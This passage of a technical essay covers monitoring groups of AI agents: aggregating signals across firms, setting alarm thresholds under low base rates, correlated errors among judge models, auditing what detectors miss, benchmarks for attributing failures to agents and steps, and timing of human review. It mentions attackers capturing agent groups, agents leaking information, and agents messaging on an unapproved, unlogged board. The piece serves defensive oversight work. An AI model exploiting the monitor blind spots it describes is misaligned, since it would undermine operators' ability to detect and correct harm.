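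Magistrali and Shani's forecast measures how susceptible a group is to capture but does not predict when capture will happen. It also requires many repetitions of a similar choice between two options. The other models they screened gave answers too one-sided to reveal a response curve on these alerts, which does not mean those models are immune. There is no obvious remedy either. Letting honest agents read each other's reasons cancelled the attackers' influence on one alert, but on another it made agents more inclined to dismiss the alert even without an attack, and the groups reached the captured state sooner.

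Pierucci and colleagues argue that a pattern in a simulated group supports strong causal claims only after researchers have compared the pattern, including its timing and thresholds, with deployed systems. Researchers have not made that comparison for either experiment. Until they do, it would be reasonable to use the response curve when designing a group, and to remeasure it after each change of model, but not to rely on it for alarms.

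### The warning before the Flash Crash

Financial markets are an older test of early warning, with much better records. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share indices fell by 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Much of the trading came from automated programs reacting to one another.

*The Microstructure of the "Flash Crash"* (Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara, 2011) claimed that an indicator called VPIN had given advance warning of the crash. VPIN (volume-synchronised probability of informed trading) measures how one-sided trading has become. It is calculated by dividing trades into buckets of equal volume and estimating how much of each bucket came from eager buyers and eager sellers. If a bucket of 1,000 contracts contains 700 from sellers and 300 from buyers, its imbalance is 400 out of 1,000, or 0.4. VPIN is the average imbalance over a run of recent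 buckets. According to the paper, it was unusually high for hours before the crash and reached a record shortly before prices collapsed.

Andersen and Bondarenko disputed this in *VPIN and the Flash Crash* (2014). They found that the indicator had peaked after the crash and was a poor predictor of the size of short-run price swings. Any predictive power it had came mainly from a mechanical link with trading volume, which anyone can observe directly. Easley and his colleagues replied that the critics had not computed the indicator properly, and the dispute was partly about how to sort trades into buys and sells.

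The same dispute can arise over group detectors for AI agents. A score built from the clinic's messages might rise before a crisis only because a busy week produces both more messages and more spending. To show that the score adds information, the operator would have to compare it with the number of orders, include busy weeks in which nothing went wrong, and fix every detail of the calculation before looking at the outcome. The operator would also need to test it on more than one crisis, because anyone who tries enough ways of computing an indicator will find one that peaked before a particular crisis.

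### Who can observe the population

Every method so far depends on somebody holding the records of the whole group. Reid and colleagues sort multi-agent systems into three tiers by how much common authority their members accept. In the first, one organisation governs all the agents. In the second, several organisations bring agents into a shared environment with agreed rules, such as a marketplace. In the third, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. They conclude that controls become harder for a single organisation to apply with each tier. The table shows how the same idea applies to detection.

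| Setting | Who holds which records | What they can detect | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation | The operator can hold all messages, tool calls and balances, and activations if it runs the models itself | All the patterns above | Channels that nobody logs |
| Shared platform | The platform holds traffic and transactions; each member holds its own agents' full logs | The platform can detect shifts in traffic and matching offers across members | Reasoning, activations and deals made elsewhere |
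| Open network | Each party holds its own agents' logs and the messages they receive | Changes in its own agents and in how strangers treat them | Most links between strangers, and the size of the population |

Even in the first setting, the operator has to know which channels the agents use. The agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face exchanged messages on a board that nobody had approved, and an interaction graph built only from approved channels would have left those links out.

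On a shared platform, there may be no one with enough records to use the strongest methods. LumiMAS needs records of thousands of normal runs of the whole group, and each member has records only of its own part. The platform could compare the offers from the clinic's two suppliers and notice that they now move together, but it would not have the reasoning of the suppliers' agents.

Firms can share counts more easily than messages, because a count doesn't reveal what a message said or a customer's name. Suppose the 500 agents from the earlier example belong to 50 firms, with ten agents each. When odd calls rise from 2 to 2.3 per agent, each firm's total goes from 20 to 23 a day, a rise of only 0.7 standard deviations, which is too small to stand out from normal variation. If all 50 firms report their daily totals to the platform, it can add them up and see the full rise of 4.7 standard deviations,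 as long as the firms' agents are independent. The firms have to agree on what an odd call is, and someone has to be responsible for acting on the combined total.

On an open network, even the total is hard to interpret. If a public service receives 1,150 unusual calls a day instead of 1,000, its 500 visiting agents may have changed their behaviour, or 75 new agents that behave as the others did before may have arrived. The service cannot tell which unless it can reliably identify agents.

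## Setting the alarm threshold

Detectors for single agents and for groups both produce a score, and the operator has to decide how high the score must be before the system alerts a person. A lower threshold catches more dangerous actions but raises more false alerts, and when danger is rare, false alerts soon outnumber real ones.

### Why most alerts are false

Let *p* be the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate. Of *N* actions, *pN* are dangerous, and the detector flags *prN* of them. The other (1 − *p*)*N* are harmless, and it flags (1 − *p*)*fN* of those. Precision is the share of alerts that are true, so *N* cancels out:

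precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose a hospital group runs many clinics like the one in the earlier examples. Its agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which 10 are dangerous. The detector has a recall of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 0.5 per cent. Each day it raises 9 true alerts and about 500 false ones, so its precision is 1.8 per cent. At five minutes per alert, review takes about 42 hours of staff time a day, which is more than five people working full time.

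Better recall would barely improve precision, which would rise only to 2.0 per cent if the detector caught all 10 dangerous actions. For half the alerts to be true, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009 per cent, or one false alert per 11,000 harmless actions.

This argument comes from Axelsson's 2000 paper on computer security, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. Axelsson imagined a small network with 1,000,000 log records and two intrusions a day, each intrusion affecting ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2 per cent would be real. Axelsson expected security staff to stop trusting a system well before that point, perhaps when half its alarms were false. He took this estimate from studies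 of power stations, mills and ships, because nobody had tested it on intrusion detection.

Published precision figures can be misleadingly high, because test sets usually contain a much higher proportion of failures than real work does. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) report 98 per cent precision for a detector of failed runs, on a test set where 87 per cent of runs had failed. They calculate that, with the same recall (63 per cent) and false-positive rate (10 per cent), precision would be 25 per cent if one run in twenty failed, and 6 per cent if one in a hundred did.

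Raising the threshold removes mainly false alarms only if false alarms score lower than true ones. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that true and false alarms from agent safety monitors often receive similar scores, so a higher threshold would discard both.

### Adding a second judge

The hospital group could instead pass each alert to a second judge, such as a language model that reasons before it answers, and call a person only if the judge confirms it. Suppose the judge keeps 90 per cent of true alerts and 5 per cent of false ones. These rates are realistic, since they are close to those Anthropic's figures imply for the second stage of Claude Code's auto mode.

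| | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Precision | Daily review | Total recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Detector alone | 9 | 500 | 1.8% | 42 hours | 90% |
| With an independent judge | 8.1 | 25 | 24% | 2.8 hours | 81% |
| With a judge that shares blind spots | 9 | 250 | 3.5% | 22 hours | 90% |

In the last row, the judge often wrongly flags the same harmless actions as the detector, so it keeps half of the false alerts. It also misses only dangerous actions that the detector has already missed, so total recall goes back up to 90 per cent. This overlap would be a drawback if the group ran the judge on every action. An independent judge with 90 per cent recall would then bring the share of dangerous actions caught by either system to 99 per cent, while adding some 5,000 false alerts a day. A judge that missed the same dangerous actions as the detector would add the false alerts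 and catch nothing new. The operator therefore has to measure the judge on alerts that the detector really raised, because its error rate on a random sample of actions can be much lower.

Language models often make the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models judge the same items. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, their votes are equivalent to about *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)φ) independent votes. With φ at 0.39, the nine judges' votes were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and by this formula even a thousand judges' votes would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1 per cent of the items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected in the whole set.

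It is unclear whether using a judge from another company solves this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer were substantially more correlated than models from different developers, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. A check that uses different evidence, such as a rule on account balances, seems more likely to help than another model reading the same text.

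### What a miss costs

Precision alone cannot settle where the threshold belongs, because a miss usually costs much more than a false alert. Let *q* be the probability that an action is dangerous. An alert has an expected cost of (1 − *q*) × C(false), and no alert has an expected cost of *q* × C(miss). The alert is the cheaper choice when

*q* > C(false) / (C(false) + C(miss))

If a false alert costs 50 dollars in delay and reviewers' time, and a miss costs 50,000 dollars, the threshold for review is a probability of harm of 50 / 50,050, or about 0.1 per cent. The group should therefore review some actions that are almost certainly harmless.

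At these prices, the independent judge costs more than it saves. It removes 475 false alerts a day, which saves 23,750 dollars, but it also removes 0.9 true ones, which costs 45,000. It would be worth using if a miss cost less than about 26,000 dollars or if, as is quite likely, the group could not find people for 42 hours of careful review. The rule depends on reviewers giving the five-hundredth alert as much attention as the first, but reviewers get tired. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend choosing a threshold by the number of alerts the team can handle. With ten hours a day, the hospital group could review its 120 highest-scoring alerts.

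Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, generalises the rule to include costs for correct decisions. He warns that people often measure these costs from different baselines. In his example, a widely used set of loan data assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases. It is easy to make a similar mistake with alerts by forgetting that a true alert also costs 50 dollars to review and may come too late. If review prevents the loss only half the time, the threshold doubles to 0.2 per cent.

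The rule also requires the score to be a real probability, and many scores are not. According to scikit-learn's *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, the cost ratio is a safe threshold only for a calibrated model with representative data. If a model is calibrated, about 20 per cent of the actions it scores at 0.2 are dangerous.

A classifier calibrated on data in which half the actions were dangerous will give scores much too high for the hospital group. Elkan shows how to correct them if only the base rate has changed. A score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1 in the balanced data. The odds of danger before any check were 1 to 1 in that data but about 1 to 10,000 at the hospitals, so the corrected odds are about 99 to 10,000, a probability of about 1 per cent. To reach the 0.1 per cent threshold, an action needs an original score of about 0.91.

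For a rare disaster, C(miss) is little more than a guess. The operator may have no past case to learn from, the worst single event may outweigh all the others together, and much of the loss may fall on patients rather than on the company making the estimate. The threshold depends heavily on this guess. At 500,000 dollars per miss, it drops to 0.01 per cent, the base rate, so even an average action would qualify for review. That would take more than 8,000 hours a day. When review would take this much time, it makes more sense to remove the agent's permission than to monitor how the agent uses it.

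### Separate thresholds by severity and response

A single threshold would treat a problem with printer paper the same as a problem with insulin. The table therefore applies the cost rule to three levels of severity and two responses, review and halt. It assumes that a needless review costs $50 and a needless halt $2,000, and that a halt is for cases where review would come too late.

| Severity | Cost of a miss | Review above | Halt the agent above |
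|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Low | $500 | 9% | 80% |
| Medium | $50,000 | 0.1% | 3.8% |
| High | $500,000 | 0.01% | 0.4% |

A scale with examples is easier to use when people cannot agree on a sum of money. In a study of flagged sessions, Anthropic graded harm from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. The operator can choose a threshold for each band and adjust it when reviewers complain of too many alerts or an incident is missed.

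Halting an agent requires much stronger evidence than sending a case for review, and a detector that is good enough for one may be poor for the other. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a probe for the moment when an agent gives in and leaks information. With a threshold strict enough for halting, the probe flagged 0.1 per cent of calls in episodes where the agent refused, but it caught only 26 per cent of leaking episodes by the first leak.

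OpenAI also sorts alerts about its internal coding agents by severity. According to AINews, OpenAI's monitor reviewed tens of millions of runs in about five months. About 1,000 conversations, many of them deliberate tests, triggered moderate-severity alerts that went to people, and none reached the highest level. That is a manageable six or seven a day, but the count doesn't measure how many problems the monitor missed.

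### Grouping repeated alerts

The false-positive rate also depends on whether the operator counts single actions or whole runs. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, shows that a detector with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate per step will flag 40 per cent of harmless ten-step tasks if its errors are independent (1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40). If the hospital group's 100,000 actions come from 1,000 runs of 100 actions each, then by the same calculation a rate of 0.5 per cent per action would trigger at least one false alert in 39 per cent of harmless runs. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) therefore defines false-alarm risk as the chance of an alarm at any point in a safe sequence.

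False alerts cluster in practice. In *Pre-Crime for Agents*, a threshold with a nominal false-alert rate of 5 per cent per call flagged 59 per cent of episodes, compared with about 69 per cent expected if calls were independent. Clustering helps reviewers because a single cause often explains many alerts.

Software can take advantage of this by combining alerts that share a run, a resource or an apparent cause into a single case. If the group's 500 false alerts came from 100 runs and each case took ten minutes, review would take about 17 hours instead of 42. Each case should keep the highest severity of any alert in it. The software should notify the reviewer again if the severity rises, another agent becomes involved or alerts become more frequent. Otherwise, the reviewer could miss a dangerous action added to a case that had already been dismissed. The case should also show how many agents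 are involved, since the same small mistake made by forty agents may amount to a crisis.

Repeated alerts can also help an operator decide when to act. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is costly when attackers are rare, while ignoring signals makes the detector useless, so it proposes waiting-time policies. The hospital group could, for example, hold a weak alert for an hour and call someone only if another arrives. One alert from its detector raises the probability of danger from 0.01 to 1.8 per cent, and a second from an independent check with the same error rates would raise it to 76 per cent. However, a second alert about the same harmless habit adds almost no evidence, and there is no time to wait when the suspected action is irreversible.

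### Recalibrating when the model or the work changes

An operator can set a threshold without any examples of failure. The software scores runs that people have confirmed as harmless, sorts the scores and picks the value that only the permitted share of those runs exceeds. Naagarajan and Streif set their threshold this way, using only successful runs.

Gao needs at least 59 independent harmless cases to be 95 per cent confident that a threshold keeps false alarms to 5 per cent. If 5 per cent of harmless cases score above some value, the chance that *n* independent cases all fall below it is 0.95 to the power *n*, which drops under 5 per cent at *n* = 59. By the same calculation, a false alarm rate of 0.5 per cent requires 598 cases. Ten attempts at one task do not count as ten independent cases.

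Even a carefully calibrated threshold may not hold for new tasks. In one of Gao's tests, thresholds set for a 10 per cent false-alarm rate produced rates of 18.7 to 20.0 per cent on tasks not used to set them. When Gao set the threshold of a probe with an AUROC of 0.92 for a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the probe detected none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. False-alarm rates can vary even more with the mix of work. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless actions in employees' ordinary work, but 19.8 per cent in Ji and colleagues' test of ambiguous requests.

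Changes to the agent also affect the detector. When Naagarajan and Streif made their agent's choice of words more random, the detector's AUROC fell from 0.818 to 0.793, and new reference runs brought it back to 0.814. This was a small change to the agent, so switching to a new model may lower the AUROC more. After every such switch, the hospital group should rescore confirmed harmless runs and reset any CUSUM threshold that depends on the old normal rate. It should not use unchecked runs from the past week, because any new misbehaviour in them would become part of the baseline, as with the clinic's urgent orders.

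### Auditing what the detector let through

Reviewing alerts shows how many were false, but finding what the detector missed requires someone to examine unflagged work, at least some of it chosen at random. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) recommends letting auditors choose much of what they examine, while selecting a portion at random or by stratified sampling so that trends are meaningful.

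A few clean audits are weak evidence that damage is rare. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) reports how often agents did damage when office tasks were repeated. Finding no damage in 8 runs is compatible with a true rate as high as 36.9 per cent, and finding none in 16 runs is compatible with a rate as high as 20.6 per cent. In one task, agents did damage in 4 of 32 runs. At that rate, an auditor who checked 8 runs would find no damage about a third of the time.

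For larger samples, *n* clean audits rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any rate above about 3/*n*. The hospital group's detector misses one dangerous action a day among some 99,500 that it does not flag. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding one such miss, auditors would have to check about 300,000 unflagged actions, which would take 25,000 hours. Whole runs are a better unit to audit. If one run in 1,000 contains a miss, auditors would need to check about 3,000 runs for the same chance of finding one, which would take 1,000 hours at twenty minutes each.

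Plain random sampling gives unbiased but very noisy estimates when defects are rare. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) describes better methods. Auditors can divide the actions into groups, or sample more heavily where they expect errors, and then weight the results. Suppose the hospital group audits 20 of the 200 actions a day that scored just below the threshold, and 20 of the remaining 99,300. Each miss found in the near-threshold group then counts as ten in the estimate.

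After 30 days, say, the auditors have found two misses near the threshold and none elsewhere. The alerts caught 270 dangerous actions, and the audits suggest that another 20 were missed, which gives an estimated recall of 93 per cent. But 600 clean audits in the larger group rule out only a miss rate above 0.5 per cent, which would still mean almost 15,000 misses. The 93 per cent is therefore safe to quote only for dangers that score close to the threshold. If the detector does not respond at all to some kind of danger, those actions would be in the larger group, where 20 audits a day would probably find them only if they were common.

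## Finding the agent and the step that caused the failure

Once a reviewer accepts that an alert is real, they still have to decide what to stop, and the agent that shows the failure is often not its source. In the factory example, the procurement agent placed the ruinous orders because the forecasting agent had misread the chart. If the reviewer stops only the procurement agent, the planning and logistics agents will keep using the wrong forecast, and the procurement agent will place the same orders again when somebody restarts it.

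The error that causes a failure can occur long before the task ends. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,140 failed traces in which this error came a median of 48 steps before the end, and more than 100 steps before it in 28.4 per cent of cases. In one trace, agents were planning a trip, and the one handling accommodation recorded nightly prices as totals for two nights. Later checks corrected a different sum in the budget but left the lodging price wrong to the end.

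### The decisive error

Lists such as MAST describe what kind of failure happened, but a reviewer also needs to know where it happened. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual definition of a decisive error. A step in a failed run is a decisive error if the run would succeed when that step is corrected, everything before it is kept, and the later steps follow from the correction. In symbols, *Z* is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, and τ(*t*) is the run τ with step *t* corrected. Step *t* is decisive if *Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τ(*t*)) = 0. If several steps qualify, the earliest one counts.

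Agent-level accuracy is the share of failed runs in which a method identifies the agent that made the decisive error. Step-level accuracy is the share in which it identifies the step where that error occurred.

Suppose three of the clinic's agents prepare for a vaccination day on Saturday:

| Step | Agent | Action |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | Coordinator | Asks how many patients have booked |
| 2 | Records | Reports 240 patients |
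| 3 | Coordinator | Asks how many doses the clinic will have on Saturday |
| 4 | Records | Reports 120 doses, overlooking that 100 of them expire on Friday |
| 5 | Coordinator | Tells the ordering agent to buy 120 more |
| 6 | Ordering | Compares suppliers |
| 7 | Ordering | Orders 120 doses |
| 8 | Coordinator | Asks the records agent to check that there will be enough |
| 9 | Records | Confirms that 120 and 120 make 240 |
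| 10 | Coordinator | Reports that everything is ready |

On Saturday the clinic has 140 usable doses for 240 patients. The ordering agent bought too few because it followed the coordinator's instructions. The decisive error is step 4, because a correct answer of 20 doses would have led to an order for 220.

Suppose an attribution method picks step 2 because the records agent might have counted cancelled bookings there. This counts as correct for agent-level accuracy but wrong for step-level accuracy. If the clinic trusts the result, it will change how the agent counts bookings, which already worked, and will run short again the next time some stock is about to expire. Naming the right agent is also much easier than naming the right step. A step picked at random from the ten would belong to the records agent three times in ten, but would be step 4 only once in ten.

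Step 9 is also a decisive error, since a proper check would have left time to order more, but the earliest-step rule excludes it. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the decisive step as the point at which failure becomes inevitable. If an agent whose explicit job is to catch mistakes misses one, the decisive step is the missed check, which here is step 9. Two benchmarks can therefore give different correct answers for the same trace, and their scores do not measure quite the same thing.

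### Who&When and its three prompts

Zhang, Yin and colleagues built the first benchmark for this task, Who&When, from 184 failed traces of 127 multi-agent systems. Of these traces, 126 come from agent teams that software assembled for each question, and they average 8.7 steps. The other 58 come from Microsoft's Magentic-One and average 51.6 steps. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the agent and step responsible for each failure. They were initially unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels and settled those by discussion.

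The researchers then had GPT-4o do the same job with three kinds of prompt. In the all-at-once method, the model receives the whole trace and names the agent and the step. In the step-by-step method, it receives one step at a time and stops at the first one it labels a mistake. In binary search, it picks the half of the trace that contains the error, then the half of that half, until one step remains. The table gives the percentage correct when the model was not given the right answer to the original question, as is usual in live operation.

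| Method | Short traces, agent | Short traces, step | Long traces, agent | Long traces, step |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random choice | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| All-at-once | 51.1 | 13.5 | 53.4 | 3.5 |
| Step-by-step | 26.0 | 15.3 | 32.8 | 8.8 |
| Binary search | 30.1 | 16.6 | 36.2 | 6.9 |

On short traces, a random guess found the step more often than any of the three prompting methods. All-at-once was best at naming the agent, probably because that takes an overview of what every agent did. Step-by-step was better at finding the exact step in long traces, but it used about five times as many tokens, and all three methods' accuracy on the step fell to nearly zero on traces of 93 to 130 steps. The model's guesses were often close, though. If a guess within five steps of the true one counted as correct, all-at-once reached 43.1 per cent on the long traces and step-by-step 33.6 per cent.

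### Recording inputs and replaying the run

Incomplete logs caused part of the difficulty. Who&When includes each agent's outputs but not its inputs, and Chen and colleagues judge that this makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21 per cent of its cases. They recorded 220 failed runs from three systems, including every agent's inputs, settings and tools. An attributor that could search these full records found the decisive step in 30 per cent of runs, compared with 17 per cent when it had only the outputs and tool logs, and its agent-level accuracy rose from 54 to 66 per cent. Operators can get this improvement just by logging the same additional information.

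Chen and colleagues also kept each system in a state where they could run it again. Their software proposed a few suspect steps, then restarted the run at those points with something changed to see what happened. This raised step-level accuracy from 30.3 to 33.3 per cent and barely changed agent-level accuracy. Replay comes closest to the definition of a decisive error because it tries the correction. But a language model's output can vary between runs, so one successful rerun may be luck. Replay also needs a safe copy of the system's environment, since the clinic cannot keep placing real vaccine orders to find out what went wrong.

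### Searching the trace more cleverly

Most methods therefore use only the log, and the newer ones try to shorten the model's input or improve the question in its prompt.

In AgentRx, according to the survey *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), a language model writes constraints that a correct run should satisfy, and software checks every step against them. A judge then receives the results instead of the raw trace. For the vaccination day, one constraint might be that reported stock must still be usable on Saturday, which step 4 violates. The method depends on a person or model thinking of that constraint.

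*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) shortens the trace by working backwards from the final result. Its software links the result to earlier steps through handoffs and repeated distinctive details, such as an order number. It also replaces repeated passages with references to the earlier ones. The model receives detailed records of the linked steps and a brief outline of the rest, and answers in a single call. On the traces of *LongRCA Bench*, this used about 22,000 tokens per trace, while a step-by-step search with the same model used up to 950,000 and found far fewer errors. The model can choose only among the linked steps, which may not include the true source if the log does not show how a piece of information travelled.

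Models of error propagation go further and try to reconstruct how the mistake spread. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, present one called EMFA, which works in five stages:

1. It finds the step where the failure became visible, such as the wrong final answer.
2. It builds a graph of which step used information from which earlier step.
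3. It follows the graph back from the visible failure, then goes forward again and marks where a deviation first appeared, where agents passed it on or changed it, and where somebody corrected it. It looks separately for loops in which agents kept trying without progress.
4. It picks at most two suspects from the graph and two from the loops.
5. A language model judges, for each suspect, whether correcting that step would have prevented the failure.

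In the vaccine example, EMFA would start at step 10 and work back through the check and the order to step 4. Going forward again, it should mark step 4 as the source and steps 5, 7 and 9 as carriers. When Liao and colleagues removed the graph branch and left only the loops, step-level accuracy on the long traces of Who&When dropped from 32.8 to 1.7 per cent. The last stage predicts the effect of the correction without running it, so it needs less computation than a replay but is less certain.

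### Training a model for the job

AgenTracer (2025) is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to find decisive errors. Liao and colleagues point out that this approach needs additional supervision and training resources.

Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, score steps without any such training. They take two versions of one model, from before and after its reinforcement learning, and score each token by

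β log(π(*a*|*s*) / π₀(*a*|*s*))

where π is the probability that the later version gives to token *a* after text *s*, π₀ is the probability from the earlier version, and β is a constant. A low score means that training made the token less likely, which suggests that it does not help with the task. The method blames the step with the lowest score. On the long traces of Who&When it came close to AgenTracer, but an operator can use it only with models whose developers publish both versions.

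In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of small open models as the models processed a trace. For a Qwen model with seven billion parameters, the probe identified the step that caused the failure in 47.6 per cent of short traces, compared with 14.3 per cent for the best of three prompts. Zheng and colleagues conclude that such models contain the information but fail to express it. That may well be right, but only the probe had labelled traces to learn from, so some of the gap could come from it learning which kinds of step the annotators usually blame.

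### Where accuracy stands in late 2026

The results on Who&When have improved a lot. All figures are percentages.

| Method and model | Short traces, agent | Short traces, step | Long traces, agent | Long traces, step |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AgenTracer | 63.7 | 37.3 | 63.8 | 20.7 |
| EMFA with GPT-4o | 66.7 | 50.0 | 74.1 | 32.8 |
| Direct prompt, Claude Opus 5 | 66.7 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 35.7 |
| CoLFA with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71.4 | 52.4 | 65.5 | 32.8 |

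The rows are not strictly comparable. CoLFA was given the correct answers to the original questions, but EMFA was not. The figures for Opus 5 come from Zheng and colleagues, who tested on only part of the benchmark. Their percentages imply that this part included 28 long traces, so one trace changes the result for long traces by 3.6 points.

Better models explain some of the progress, but the method still matters. When Luo and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the all-at-once prompt, it found the decisive step in 2 of the 58 long traces, no better than GPT-4o in 2025. With RAFFLES, which examines the trace in several rounds, the same model found the step in 21. With CoLFA, it found the step in 19 and used about a fifth as many tokens as with RAFFLES over the whole benchmark.

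*LongRCA Bench* is a harder test and probably closer to what an operator would face. Its traces average 156 steps and cover software repair, command-line work, travel planning, everyday services and websites. The failures arose in ordinary work, and 22 computer science students labelled them. Zhang, Feng and colleagues also developed a method, RCTA, which first picks out suspect steps. It then compares each one with the instruction the agent received, to decide whether the agent made the error or inherited it. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, RCTA found the exact step in 24.1 per cent of traces, compared with 13.2 per cent for the best of five older methods. On a subset of 200 traces, stronger models improved RCTA's accuracy only slightly, from 27.0 per cent to 30.0 with GPT-5.6 Sol and 31.5 with Kimi K3.

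RCTA named the right agent in 51.1 per cent of the full set. This is only a modest improvement on always blaming the agent most often at fault in each of the five sources, which involves no reading and would be right 40.3 per cent of the time.

Longer traces are harder, but accuracy does not fall steadily with length. Using the same model, the five older methods found 30.4 to 36.4 per cent of decisive steps on Who&When and only 2.8 to 13.2 per cent on *LongRCA Bench*, though the benchmarks differ in their tasks as well as their trace lengths. Within *LongRCA Bench*, every method did best on the shortest group of traces, but results across the longer groups were uneven, and RCTA's accuracy rose from 18.6 per cent on the second-longest group to 23.6 per cent on the longest. Liao and colleagues report that EMFA's accuracy held up fairly well across six length groups of Who&When, but each group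 contains only 9 to 11 traces.

### When a failure has several causes

All of these scores are based on the assumption that each failure has one correct answer. Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* that this assumption is often false, because people disagree about what the agents should have done. One analyst may think that an agent should have searched the web before writing any code, while another may find either order acceptable, so they will blame different steps.

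To measure how far people agree on which step caused a failure, In and colleagues had three experienced engineers independently label every step of 289 traces. Of the steps that at least one engineer blamed, all three blamed only 16.2 per cent, and just one engineer blamed 56.1 per cent. The labels behind *LongRCA Bench* show the same problem. When two annotators worked on one trace, they agreed on the agent in 66.1 per cent of cases and on the exact step in 40.3 per cent, and in 38.1 per cent their answers were more than 20 steps apart. Experts later settled the disagreements, but a method that finds the official step a quarter of the time looks less weak given how often the annotators disagreed.

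To address this, In and colleagues keep all the opinions and rank the steps by how many experts blamed them. An attributor also ranks the steps, by running a model several times and counting how often it picks each one. The score, nDCG, measures how well the two rankings agree. It divides each step's value by log₂(position + 1), so that the top places count most, then adds up the results and divides the total by that of a perfect ranking.

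Suppose all three experts blame step 4 of the vaccine trace, two blame step 9 and one blames step 5. A perfect ranking scores 3/1 + 2/1.58 + 1/2, or 4.76. A method that ranks step 9 first, then 4, then 5, scores 2/1 + 3/1.58 + 1/2, or 4.39. Its nDCG is 4.39/4.76, or 0.92, while the single-answer rule would give it 0.

On this measure, counting the top five places, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.58 on long traces and 0.80 on short ones, compared with 0.24 and 0.42 for random rankings. Combining models from different companies improved the results further. In and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the poor results on earlier benchmarks came from the single-answer assumption and not from a lack of ability. Newer models and methods have also done much better on Who&When, with its single answers unchanged, so the early results were partly due to a lack of ability. The score of 0.58 on long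 traces also means that many serious errors are still ranked too low.

Even a ranking of steps may not help when no single step caused the crisis. At the clinic, cancelling any one order would only have kept the shared account going for a few more hours. An attributor set up to find the step responsible would presumably still pick one. Yang and colleagues' test of removing the connection between the agents would be more useful in that case.

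### Ranking places to look, or stopping an agent

These methods are accurate enough to help a reviewer decide where to start reading. On *LongRCA Bench*, RCTA's answer was within five steps of the labelled error in 37.4 per cent of traces. A reviewer who reads the step it names and the five on either side therefore has better than a one-in-three chance of finding the error after reading about 7 per cent of an average trace. A list of several suspects from more than one model should include the source of the failure more often than a single answer does.

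The methods are also more useful for analyzing many failures together than for diagnosing one. On the long Who&When traces, all three 2025 prompts correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often, even though they rarely found the exact step. An operator with a few hundred failed runs could count the errors attributed to each agent to decide which one to repair first.

Software that automatically stopped the named agent would often stop the wrong one and leave the faulty one running, since attribution is right only about half the time on *LongRCA Bench*. The clinic's managers would want to know this before letting a program switch off the pharmacy agent based on an attribution score. These figures also come from complete traces of tasks that had already failed. During a live crisis the trace is incomplete, and the decisive error may not look like an error yet. Zhang, Feng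 and colleagues did not test their method under those conditions. Luo and colleagues note that nobody has yet checked whether CoLFA's attributions help people repair a system.

Stopping the right agent may not be enough either. After step 5 of the vaccine example, halting the records agent would change nothing, because the wrong figure has already reached the coordinator. Somebody has to correct the figure and hold the order. If time is short, the reviewer can pause the whole group before finding the cause, then use the ranked list to decide which agents can safely restart and what they need to be told.

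## Human review and escalation

A human reviewer has to decide whether to pause a group of agents before anyone knows the cause of a suspected problem. Like automated detectors, reviewers miss some dangers and halt some harmless work, and researchers have begun to measure how often they do so.

### Approving, supervising and answering alerts

A person can approve actions beforehand, supervise agents with the power to interrupt them, or do other work until an alert arrives. An agent that needs approval cannot act before the approver answers, but it also has to wait. Supervisors and people who answer alerts step in later, so they can prevent harm only if

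detection delay + time to reach someone + time to decide + time to stop < time until the harm is irreversible

Suppose a detector raises the alert about the clinic's account at one o'clock on Wednesday, when 10,000 dollars are left. At 1,000 dollars an hour, the balance will fall below the 3,000 needed for insulin at noon on Thursday. That leaves seven working hours, which is plenty of time for somebody to answer. When an agent emails patient records to a supplier, there is almost no time to respond before the harm is done, so only a check before the action can help.

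| Role | Suits | Suits badly |
|---|---|---|
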